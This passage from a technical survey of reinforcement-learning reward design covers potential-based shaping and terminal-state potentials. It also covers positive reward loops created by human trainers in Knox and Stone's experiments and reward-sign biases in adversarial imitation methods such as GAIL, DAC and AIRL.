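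Grześ's argument shows why the factor γ is necessary. Grześ counts how often the agent enters and leaves each state, discounting later visits. The agent leaves a state one step after it enters, so the discounted number of departures is γ times the discounted number of arrivals, apart from the visit that starts the episode. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s) for each arrival at s and subtracts Φ(s) for each departure, so the two totals cancel except at the start. Without the factor γ, the totals differ by an amount that depends on which states the agent visits.

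Despite the converse, a reward that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks. One example is the corridor robot's reward of 5 for entering the middle square, since at γ = 0.9 the robot still did best to leave. If the exit were 15 steps away instead of five, the same reward would keep the robot in the corridor forever. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A designer needs to know the task to use this larger set, but potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge.

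### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any Φ, but some choices help the agent much more than others. The ideal choice is the value of each state under the best policy. The best action then has an expected reward of 0 at every step and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent could choose well by looking only one step ahead.

Ng and colleagues approximated this ideal in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In the set-up, as Klassen describes it, each step earns a reward of −1, with no discounting. A move goes in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares nearer per step. From D squares away, it needs about D/0.8 steps, so Ng and colleagues set Φ to −D/0.8.

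On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, the start is 18 squares from the goal, so Φ is −22.5 there. Moving one square closer to the goal adds 1.25 to the reward, and moving one square farther away subtracts 1.25. Away from the edges, trying to move towards the goal earns an average of −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 per step, and trying to move away from it earns an average of −2. Without shaping, both earn −1, and the agent can't tell which is better until it has learned something about the states they lead to.

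They also tested half this potential, which underestimates the distance. The averages are then −0.5 and −1.5, so the signal is half as strong but still favours the right direction.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the number of flags it had collected, n. With t as an estimate of the steps needed for the whole task, the potential was

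Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The task has five stages, and the 0.5 comes from assuming the agent is halfway through the current one. If t is 100, Φ is −90 at the start and −70 after the first flag, so each flag earns 20. The agent can't collect the same flag twice, so it can't earn that 20 again. Klassen concludes that the idea of a potential can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

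### What happens when the episode ends

The proof left two terms, γ^N Φ(s_N) and −Φ(s₀). In a task that ends, the first term doesn't shrink to zero, and the agent can change it by ending the episode in a different state, so the guarantee can fail.

Grześ gives an example in which an agent starts in a state with a potential of 0 and can reach either of two endings in one step. The first ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, for example, the first is worth 990 and the second 109.9.

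The solution is to set Φ to 0 wherever an episode ends and still apply the formula on the final step. If the last state before the end has a potential of 1,000, the shaping reward on the final step is then −1,000, which cancels what the agent gained by reaching that state. In earlier work, Grześ had suggested giving no shaping reward on the final step. That doesn't solve the problem, because the designer could have given the same misleading potentials to the states just before the two endings, and the agent would keep what it had gained by reaching them.

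This condition also explains why a constant bonus is harmless in some tasks and harmful in others. Suppose Φ is −100 in every state and γ is 0.99. The formula gives −99 + 100 = 1 on every step, which is the constant bonus from the earlier sections. In a task that never ends, this bonus changes no choices. In a corridor with an exit, Φ must be 0 at the exit, so the final step earns 0 + 100 = 100, which equals the discounted total of the future bonuses the robot gives up by leaving. An ordinary survival bonus lacks this final reward, so the robot has a reason to stay.

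Reaching a time limit also ends an episode. Suppose the corridor robot's potential, Φ, rises by 20 with each square it advances, reaching 180 on the square beside the exit, and is 0 at the exit itself. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps, and γ is 0.99. Walking straight to the exit earns a discounted return of 91.4. If the designer doesn't set Φ to 0 when time runs out, a robot standing beside the exit at that moment keeps 0.99^50 × 180, or 108.9, so it does better by never leaving. With a limit of 1,000 steps, discounting would reduce that leftover to less than 0.01. Grześ recommends a potential of 0 for whichever state the agent is in when the episode stops, although the same state can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

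If the algorithm uses Pardo and colleagues' correction for time limits, which adds the estimated value of the last state, the designer should leave Φ unchanged at the time limit. In the shaped task, that value is already lower by Φ(s_N), so it cancels the leftover term. Setting Φ to 0 as well would subtract the potential twice.

The one exception to the need for a zero potential is when there is no discounting, every policy eventually reaches a goal, and all goals have the same potential. The leftover term is then the same for every policy, because it is the average potential of the goals, weighted by how often the agent reaches each. In Klassen's row of squares, the potential of 9 at the goal does no harm because there is only one goal.

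With several agents, a nonzero potential on the state where a game ends can create a new stable outcome. Grześ uses a two-step game in which two players earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't, while a safe alternative earns 9. No pair of strategies that leads to the loss is stable, because the first player can always do better by taking the safe alternative. But if the game ends at the losing state and the designer gives that state a large enough potential, the players have a reason to aim for it, and neither can do better by switching alone.

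### When a safe potential doesn't help

A potential that leaves the best policy unchanged may still make it harder to learn. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows why by comparing two learners that store a separate estimate for every action in every state. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts its estimates for each state at that state's potential, Φ. Given the same experience, both make the same corrections at every step. If they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, they also behave the same way.

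For such learners, potential-based shaping amounts to setting the starting estimates, as Sutton and Barto recommended. It has the same weakness: if the starting guess is bad, the agent must unlearn it. Suppose a wall separates the robot from a goal two squares away, and the only route around it begins with six steps in the wrong direction. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, the robot loses potential on each of those six steps and recovers it only on the far side of the wall. The detour is still the best policy, but the shaping rewards encourage an agent that has never completed it to turn back.

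A potential can also reward an agent for standing still. If Φ is −10 and γ is 0.99, staying in the same state earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 on every step. Over a never-ending episode, these rewards add up to 10 after discounting. Shaping adds the same amount to every other path from that state, including the path to the goal, so standing still has no advantage. The undiscounted total can still mislead, as in the previous section, because an idle agent collects 30 in 300 steps.

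Such rewards can't fully explain why some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents looped under potential-based shaping, because some still failed without them. Those agents saw only a small patch of the grid, but the theorem still applies, because the telescoping sum holds for any path, however the agent chooses its moves. The theorem compares the returns of policies and doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy.

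For some algorithms, an accurate potential makes no difference. R-MAX, described in the previous section, builds a model of the task and works out the best policy in that model, treating unexplored states as endings with a very high value. If Φ is 0 in those states, shaping leaves the best policy in the model unchanged, so the agent explores as it would without shaping. Grześ shows that Φ can guide the agent only through its values in unexplored states. If those values are positive and higher for states nearer the goal, the agent explores the more promising states first. The values don't have to be accurate, and R-MAX keeps its usual guarantees as long as none is negative.

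Zhai and colleagues object that a suitable Φ is hard to obtain. The ideal potential is the value of each state, which the agent is trying to learn. On an open grid, the distance to the goal is a good guide to that value. In a maze, the designer needs the length of the shortest open path, and a complicated video game may have no simple measure of how much remains to be done.

This objection concerns the method's usefulness, since the best policy stays the same even with a poor Φ. Researchers have tried to address it by learning Φ from data. Grześ notes that, under fairly mild conditions, Φ may even change during training, so the designer doesn't need a finished version at the start. But most of the evidence that potential-based shaping speeds up learning comes from small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) tests the method on a simulated humanoid robot. It notes that most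 earlier studies used grid worlds or other systems with few variables, and that robotics researchers had mainly used ordinary shaping.

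## Human trainers whose praise kept agents from the goal

Potential-based shaping works because the designer's formula takes back a reward whenever the agent moves away from the goal. A person who trains an agent by pressing one key for praise and another for punishment has no such formula. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents whose only rewards came from such trainers. Most of the trainers unintentionally created a loop with a positive total reward, and agents that gave enough weight to future rewards often never reached the goal.

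### Two keys and a habit of praise

In these experiments, the trainer watches the agent and presses one key for +1 and another for −1. Several quick presses send a stronger signal. A program called TAMER uses the presses to build a model that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for each action in each state. People take a moment to react, so TAMER credits each press to what the agent was doing a fraction of a second earlier. The agent uses the model's predictions as its rewards.

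People who train agents this way tend to praise more than they punish. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive rewards than negative ones in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone reviewed two of their own earlier experiments, in which 27 people taught agents to play *Tetris* and 19 taught them to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance can't explain this, because eight of the *Tetris* trainers had agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game, and all eight gave more praise than punishment.

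With this much praise, at least one repeatable path is likely to be a positive circuit. Without discounting, no reward at the goal can exceed the return from repeating that circuit forever. In Knox and Stone's example with discounting, a circuit that averages a reward of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.99 is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

A trainer would find it hard to make reaching the goal more rewarding than repeating this circuit. If every step on the way to the goal also earns 0.5, like the constant bonus described earlier, the final step has to earn more than 50. At one point per key press, the trainer would need more than 50 presses for that step, and a step lasts 0.8 seconds in one of Knox and Stone's tasks. The trainer could instead try to give rewards that create no positive circuits, but Knox and Stone suspect that people would find this very unnatural.

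### Nineteen trainers and one hill

In their first test, Knox and Stone reused the 19 trainers' rewards from the driving task, known as mountain car, in which the car has to go back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. They built a fixed reward model from each trainer's key presses and had agents learn from it at 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes, which ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps. The agents used a version of Sarsa(λ), the method used in the bicycle task, that also looked up to three steps ahead.

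At γ = 1, the agents ran out of time in all of the last 500 episodes with every one of the 19 reward models, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, this happened with 18 of the 19 models. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and each repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

At γ = 1, these agents drove well at first, for a period that varied with the reward model, and then quickly got worse. With every model, they ended up collecting more predicted praise per episode than at γ = 0. The agents were getting better at earning reward as they got worse at the task, which is what happens in an optimal trap, not in a simple failure to learn.

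The trainers had worked with agents at γ = 0, which act only on the next reward. They might have used the keys differently if the agents had looked further ahead. In the next experiment, Knox and Stone therefore had people train agents with the discount factors they were testing.

### A robot frog looking for water

Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked each trainer to teach "Kermitbot", a simulated robot frog, to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves. The trainers could use the keys however they chose, and training stopped once the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

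The agent, called VI-TAMER, used value iteration to update the value of every square about 40 times per step. It therefore behaved almost as well as possible under the current reward model, so if it stayed away from the water, the likely cause was the rewards and the discount factor.

Knox and Stone recruited ten people for each of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. After they removed unusable records, the groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers. The share of agents that reached the water all five times fell as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone compared the groups using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the discount factor had no effect. That probability was 0.0006 for 0 against 1, 0.0325 for 0 against 0.9, and 0.4444 for 0 against 0.7, so the last comparison gave no evidence of a difference. They plot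 the success rates without printing the counts, but these results fit 10 of 10 agents succeeding at a discount factor of 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1.

Within each group, every agent that never reached the water had a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did. The highest ratio at which an agent still succeeded fell as the discount factor rose.

Some trainers seem to have noticed that praise wasn't working. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more praise than punishment, but most of those at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 gave more punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

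After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Half of the trainers who had mostly punished their agents still created one, because a few well-praised steps are enough to make a loop's total reward positive. The seven trainers who avoided positive circuits had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment. All ten trainers in the γ = 0 group, which was the most successful, had created positive circuits.

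### Why short-sighted agents reached the water

Agents could succeed at γ = 0, where a reward 19 steps away counts for nothing, because many trainers rewarded each correct move. The agent could reach the water by following the next reward, without valuing the water itself.

Suppose a trainer's rewards average +1 for each move along the correct route, including the last one, and −0.2 for each move back. A move forward and a move back earn 0.8 in total, so together they form a positive circuit. The table compares the agent's two options on the square next to the water, counting the next reward in full.

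| Discount factor | Enter the water and end the episode | Step back, then go back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.68 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 39.7 |

An agent with γ = 0 ignores the praise it could earn after stepping back, so it makes the correct move on every square. Above a γ of about 0.70, the agent starts to prefer the circuit. Real trainers are less consistent than this one, but their agents showed a similar pattern. They did nearly as well at γ = 0.7 as at γ = 0, and much worse at 0.9.

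Short-sighted agents are also easier to build. At γ = 0, the value of an action is its predicted reward, so the agent only has to learn to predict the trainer's key presses. But the trainer has to teach the whole route move by move, and learning which moves the trainer likes doesn't help the agent find another way if the route is blocked.

Other researchers who trained agents with human rewards had already made them short-sighted, although nobody had pointed out the pattern. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects had used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, except for one that used 0.99. That project's time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13 per cent as much as an immediate one.

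### Letting the praise continue after the goal

Knox and Stone wanted a remedy that would also work for agents that look far ahead. They rejected making all rewards negative, because the trainer could then no longer mark some endings as failures. Instead, when the agent reached the goal, which was the water, the program put it back at the start and treated this as an ordinary move. For the agent, the task never ended, so the value of reaching the water included all the praise it could earn on later trips.

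In the example above, an agent that keeps walking the correct route now earns 1 on every step. At γ = 0.99 this is worth 100, compared with 39.7 for stepping back and staying in the circuit, and the correct route is better at every discount factor below 1. Adding the same amount of praise to every step also does no harm, just as the constant bonus does none in a task that never ends. A trainer who gave especially strong praise in one place could still create a loop that earned more per step than the full route.

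Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with this change, recruiting 25 trainers for each discount factor and keeping between 20 and 23 of them. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps, the highest success rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. Tasks that never end normally need γ below 1, and among the groups with γ below 1, no difference in success was statistically significant. More praise was no longer associated with failure, and at γ = 0.9 and below it was associated with success.

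The two experiments used different people, so small differences between their results mean little. For example, restarting the agent can't affect its choices at γ = 0, yet the second group did somewhat worse there than the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

Looking further ahead also made the agents more adaptable. Knox and Stone tested the agents that had reached the water five times by starting them from ten squares that were not on the best route, some of which they might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents found the water from all ten squares within 100 steps. Agents with lower discount factors succeeded less often, although they may also have had less practice on those squares.

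In a second test, an obstacle blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. Knox and Stone conclude that the agents at γ = 0.99 had learned something about the goal as well as the route, although more than half of them failed this test.

### When the agent updates only nearby squares

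VI-TAMER could update every square 40 times per step because there were only 30 squares. In a larger task, an agent has to focus on states it can soon reach, as many common learning algorithms do. Knox and Stone therefore built a second agent that updated its estimates by trying out possible 40-step paths from its current square. It used the same grid, γ = 0.99 and the same restart at the goal.

This agent did much worse, taking an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every square. It was also much less likely to reach the water ten times within 450 steps (p = 0.0001). It made fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this explains the gap, because four times as many updates would have let it search all possible moves less than one step further ahead.

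They suspect that praise was again the cause. Both agents started with every value at zero. Praise near the start raised the values of the squares there, while distant squares that the second agent hadn't yet updated stayed at zero. The agent therefore kept returning to familiar squares. While it stayed there, the trainer couldn't reward moves near the water, and those rewards might have drawn it onward.

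This is a learning trap, since the route to the water would earn more if the agent discovered it. Optimism about unexplored states, as in R-MAX, could lead the agent to find that route. Knox and Stone warn that a human trainer might not have the patience for this, because the agent would spend a long time exploring against the trainer's feedback and would seem unable to learn. They suggest a milder version in which the agent starts by assuming that unknown actions earn about the average reward, but they didn't test it.

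For agents that updated mainly nearby squares, restarting at the goal brought no clear improvement over ending the episode. The benefit of restarting may have been hidden by an advantage that ending the episode gives trainers. If the water is the only way to end the episode, a trainer can punish every move and the agent will head for the water. Knox and Stone removed this advantage by adding a pit that also ended the episode and was closer to the start than the water, so that constant punishment would drive the agent into the pit.

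With the pit in place, the agent that updated every square still did far better with restarts than without them (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times). Restarts still made no significant difference for the agent with local updates. Without restarts, the agent with local updates did better than the one that updated every square (p = 0.0365). Knox and Stone suggest that it was less likely to get stuck in a positive circuit because it was worse at finding them.

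Knox and Stone also repeated the mountain-car test with restarts. The cars reached the hilltop sooner at every discount factor from 0.3 up, by an average of 153 steps at γ = 0.99. The cars still performed poorly above 0.9 and did best on average at 0.7. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted agents for current applications. They recommend restarts and longer planning for research, where the problem of local updates is still open.

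### Praise as a message

Later researchers treated positive circuits as a known hazard of human feedback. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (2016) lists them among the biggest problems in the area, along with working out which action a piece of feedback refers to. One way to avoid them is to leave out praise. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) discusses this option for systems that detect a person's reactions, including brain signals that follow errors. Most of these systems detect only negative feedback. According to the paper, this can prevent positive circuits, but an agent without praise receives less information and may find complex tasks harder to learn.

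Trainers don't always favour praise. In a navigation task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the trainer gave mostly negative feedback early on and almost no feedback once the agent behaved correctly. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), Eggers, Dai and Gombolay did find the usual bias towards praise. They asked 14 people to judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of which showed clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 when the robot had a cute face and 1.71 when it had a plainer one, although this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

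Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER so that it randomly turned some praise into punishment if the trainer kept praising poor actions. In a small test where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, this version scored higher than ordinary TAMER. The researchers present the change as a way to break out of positive circuits, but TAMER considers only the reward it predicts for its next action, so expected later praise can't have kept it in a loop. The change more likely helped by correcting praise for wrong moves. The modified version also needs a separate reward from the task to judge which actions are poor, and Knox and Stone's agents had no such reward.

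In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues showed in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people create positive circuits even when they punish as much as they praise. They asked participants to train cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The participants rated 24 separate moves on a scale from −1, an electric shock, to +1, a few treats. The average rating across the 39 people in the analysis was −0.03, not significantly different from zero. Yet 38 of the 39 sets of ratings would have kept a reward-maximizing dog with γ = 0.99 in a loop.

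One such loop went along the path and back through the garden. Its six moves earned an average total of +1.20, because the praise for the correct moves outweighed the punishment for the wrong ones. Ho and colleagues also asked participants which combinations of praise and punishment a dog would prefer to no feedback. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created a loop that a dog would want to repeat. A general bias towards praise makes positive loops more likely, but rewarding each correct step can be enough to create them.

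A trainer who followed Skinner's method would stop rewarding the early steps once the dog had mastered them. In a second experiment, participants trained a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of their feedback. They praised the early steps less as the dog improved, but didn't stop praising them. After two days of perfect performance, the average reward for the six-move loop was still +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, that average fell to +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. The participants still praised the steps before the goal, however.

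Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise mainly to tell the learner that a move was correct, and they describe a learner that would interpret it this way. It considers every policy the trainer might be trying to teach and updates the probability of each one after every piece of feedback:

P(policy | feedback so far) ∝ P(policy) × P(feedback so far | policy).

If the trainer praises a step towards the house, policies that include that step become more likely. Praising the same step again adds evidence that it is correct, but gives the learner no reason to go back and repeat it. TAMER at γ = 0 treats praise similarly, because it chooses the next move by predicted reward and never adds up the praise it could collect later.

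## Imitation learning with rewards that are always positive

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task instead of judging the agent's moves one at a time, and a program derives the rewards from the recordings. In one popular family of methods, a common formula makes every reward positive, whatever the demonstrations contain. The agent may then collect more reward by putting off the goal than by reaching it, even if every demonstration ends at the goal.

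### A classifier as the source of rewards

The simplest kind of imitation learning trains a program to predict the expert's action in each state. Small mistakes soon take the program into states the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. Adversarial imitation learning reduces this problem by letting the agent practise in the environment. Its best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016.

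GAIL alternates between training an agent and training a classifier called the discriminator, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert rather than the agent. First the agent acts for a while, and the discriminator learns from a mixture of the agent's and the expert's steps, each labelled with its source. Then the discriminator stays fixed while the agent learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with D. If the agent learns to copy the expert perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and D is 0.5 at every step.

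### How the formula fixes the sign

Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward. The table shows three of them, with natural logarithms.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three give more reward for behaviour that looks more like the expert's. But D and 1 − D lie between 0 and 1, where logarithms are negative, so −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative. Training the discriminator changes the size of these rewards but never their sign. GAIL used −log(1 − D), and a later method called AIRL uses the difference in the last column, which can have either sign. (Some papers, including the original GAIL paper, define D as the probability that the behaviour is not the expert's, so their formulas look different.)

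The sign of the reward would matter much less if every episode had the same length. But many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, and many programs then give the absorbing state a reward of 0. Always-positive rewards therefore encourage the agent to prolong the episode, as a survival bonus does, while always-negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early.

### A loop before the goal

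*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a three-state task. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal.

A fully trained discriminator compares how often each step occurs in the two sets of data. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never steps back, so that step has a D of 0 and a reward of 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards because they use base-10 logarithms, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

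At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The route with the loop has a return of 2.44, because the agent collects the reward for the first step twice and reaches the goal only two steps later. The expert's route would be better only if the reward for the first step were less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for the last one, or about 2 per cent of it, but here it is 63 per cent.

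This can happen even when the discount factor is well below 0.99. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) consider an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and earn R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating earns R on every second step, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²), which is at least R whenever γ is about 0.618 or more.

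### Why any ending is attractive when every reward is negative

Always-negative rewards remove the incentive to loop, but they can make an agent prefer failing early to reaching the goal. Suppose the corridor has a pit beside the starting square, and falling in also ends the episode. The expert always walks the ten steps to the exit. If the discriminator gives D = 0.5 for each step to the right, the reward log D is −0.69 per step, or −6.6 in total at γ = 0.99. The expert never steps into the pit, so D might be 0.01 there, which gives a reward of −4.6. The robot therefore does better by jumping into the pit, even though that step has the lowest reward in the corridor, because it receives that reward only once.

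Kostrikov and colleagues note that the reward log D suits tasks the agent should finish quickly, but leads agents to collapse in tasks where they should stay alive. AIRL's formula can cause the same problem early in training. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. The agent then learns to end its episodes early before it learns to imitate the expert.

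### A third of the expert's score without demonstrations

An agent can learn a good deal from the sign of the reward alone. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the simulated one-legged hopping robot, whose episodes end when it falls, with a discriminator that always output 0.5. The robot therefore earned a constant 0.69 for every step it stayed up and received no information about the expert. It scored around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's score but higher than that of a program trained to predict the expert's actions. A fairly good score for GAIL on this task is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned from the demonstrations.

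With the same formula, −log(1 − D), and a reward of 0 after the episode ended, the agent completely failed to learn from 600 demonstrations of tasks with a goal. In these tasks, a simulated robot arm had to touch one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

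Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator set the reward for the absorbing state too. Their method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), does this in four steps:

1. When an episode ends in success or failure, the program adds an absorbing state after the last step, and then one more step from the absorbing state to itself. It does this to the expert's recordings as well as the agent's.
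2. It gives every state an extra input, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for all others. The absorbing state's other inputs are all 0.
3. The discriminator trains on the added steps along with the rest, so it produces a value of D for the absorbing state and therefore a reward, rₐ.
4. The agent treats rₐ as a reward that continues forever. If the last step before the end earns r, its value rises from r to r + γrₐ/(1 − γ).

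A program could insert the formula in step 4 directly. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable than letting the agent learn the value through its ordinary updates.

Suppose the robot in the corridor without the pit has learned to copy the expert, so D is 0.5 for every step to the right and for the absorbing state. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69 for each of these and 0 for a step to the left, which the expert never takes. The table compares the robot's two options on the square beside the exit at γ = 0.99.

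| Reward in the absorbing state | Take the exit | Step back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0.69 | 34.5 |
| Learned (0.69 per step) | 69.3 | 34.5 |

The robot earns the same rewards as before for moving inside the corridor, but taking the exit is now better because it no longer ends the rewards. Knox and Stone's restarts worked similarly, by letting praise continue after the goal.

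Delay also raises the reward for finishing. With the extra step, each ten-step demonstration has eleven steps, one of them in the absorbing state. If the robot wanders for 50 steps before it takes the exit, only one of its 51 steps is in the absorbing state. D for that state rises to 51/62, or 0.82, and the reward rises from 0.69 to 1.73 per step. The robot still has to reach the exit occasionally to learn this. In a task where the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data, so D is close to 0 there and falling becomes unattractive.

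With this change, the simulated arm quickly learned both block tasks. DAC also reuses old experience, which cut the practice it needed about tenfold on average. Its advantage over GAIL on standard tasks therefore doesn't show how much the absorbing-state reward contributed.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, provide clearer evidence. They trained more than 500,000 agents with different settings on ten tasks. In five of these, an episode ended early if a robot fell over or dropped a pen, so longer episodes usually meant better behaviour. When the absorbing state had no learned reward, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas on these five tasks. This advantage disappeared when the absorbing state had a learned reward. The researchers infer that much of the learning had come from the bias towards long episodes rather than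 from imitation. None of the five tasks ended at a goal, however, so the study provides little evidence about loops.

Researchers can also test for the bias directly. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a pair of tasks in which the agent can either alternate between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an algorithm that always favours long episodes, or always short ones, does well on one task and badly on the other. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length. This keeps the bias from affecting the comparison, though the algorithm may still have it.

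### When success and failure share an absorbing state

Jena and colleagues object that DAC gives the same reward after a good ending as after a bad one. All endings lead to the same absorbing state, whose inputs contain no record of how the agent got there. The discriminator can still penalize a bad ending, but only at the single step that leads to it.

The corridor with the pit shows how little difference this may make. With −log(1 − D) and a learned reward of 0.69 in the absorbing state, walking to the exit is worth 69.3 and jumping into the pit is worth 68.6. If the robot has rarely ended an episode, D for the absorbing state may be as high as 0.9, which gives 2.30 per step. The pit is then worth 228 and the exit 215, because the pit gets the robot to the absorbing state sooner. Further training would lower D again as the robot ended more of its episodes, but a learning algorithm might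 settle on jumping into the pit before then.

Jena and colleagues ran their tests on five small grid tasks, using demonstrations from a trained agent. In the first two tasks in the table, an episode ended early only if the agent succeeded. In the others, opening the wrong door or touching lava could also end it. Each figure is the success rate over 60 attempts, 20 from each of three training runs.

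| Task | −log(1 − D) | log D | DAC | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a square | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlock a door and reach a square | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Open a red door, then a blue one | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Cross a room with lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |

Agents trained with the always-positive formula almost never succeeded, and their episodes ran to the time limit. DAC's 26 per cent on the last task is about what an agent would score by opening one of the four doors at random, as the objection predicts. But Jena and colleagues tested their own version of DAC, which learned only from recent experience, so the original might have done better. Agents trained with the always-negative formula scored at least 83 per cent on every task, better than Jena and colleagues' argument about early endings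 would suggest.

They recommend AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), because a wrong step reduces the agent's total reward and the agent no longer gains by looping. Their proof assumes an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action and −R for every other action. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that a real discriminator gives mostly negative rewards early in training. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that AIRL's formula did poorly on a set of simple video games, and they suspect that negative rewards led the agents to end their games early.

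### Later refinements

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) returns to the direct formula that Kostrikov and colleagues had found unstable. Its algorithm learns the values of actions without a separate discriminator. Its targets are a fixed reward for the expert's steps and a lower one for the agent's, so it can calculate the value of the absorbing state as that reward divided by 1 − γ. It also limits all value estimates to the range these rewards allow, which keeps them from growing out of control. In a small test, an agent had to reach the middle of a square without entering an area that ended the episode. An earlier algorithm that valued the absorbing state at 0 often failed, while the version with the calculated value succeeded.

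Always-positive rewards remain in use. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains walking robots with an imitation reward between 0 and 1. The robots only have to keep walking, so there is no goal to put off. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 reward formulas and tested each on a version of the video game *Space Invaders*. The best one also gives rewards between 0 and 1. It did better overall than the older formulas on other games and on simulated robots, which they credit to its limited range and the near-zero reward it gives for poor actions. However, staying alive helps in *Space Invaders*, and the robot tasks had a fixed length of 1,000 steps, so neither would have shown whether the formula makes agents avoid finishing. An agent that copies the expert perfectly still earns 0.25 per step under this formula. In the corridor, looping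 would again earn more than leaving unless the absorbing state also had a reward.

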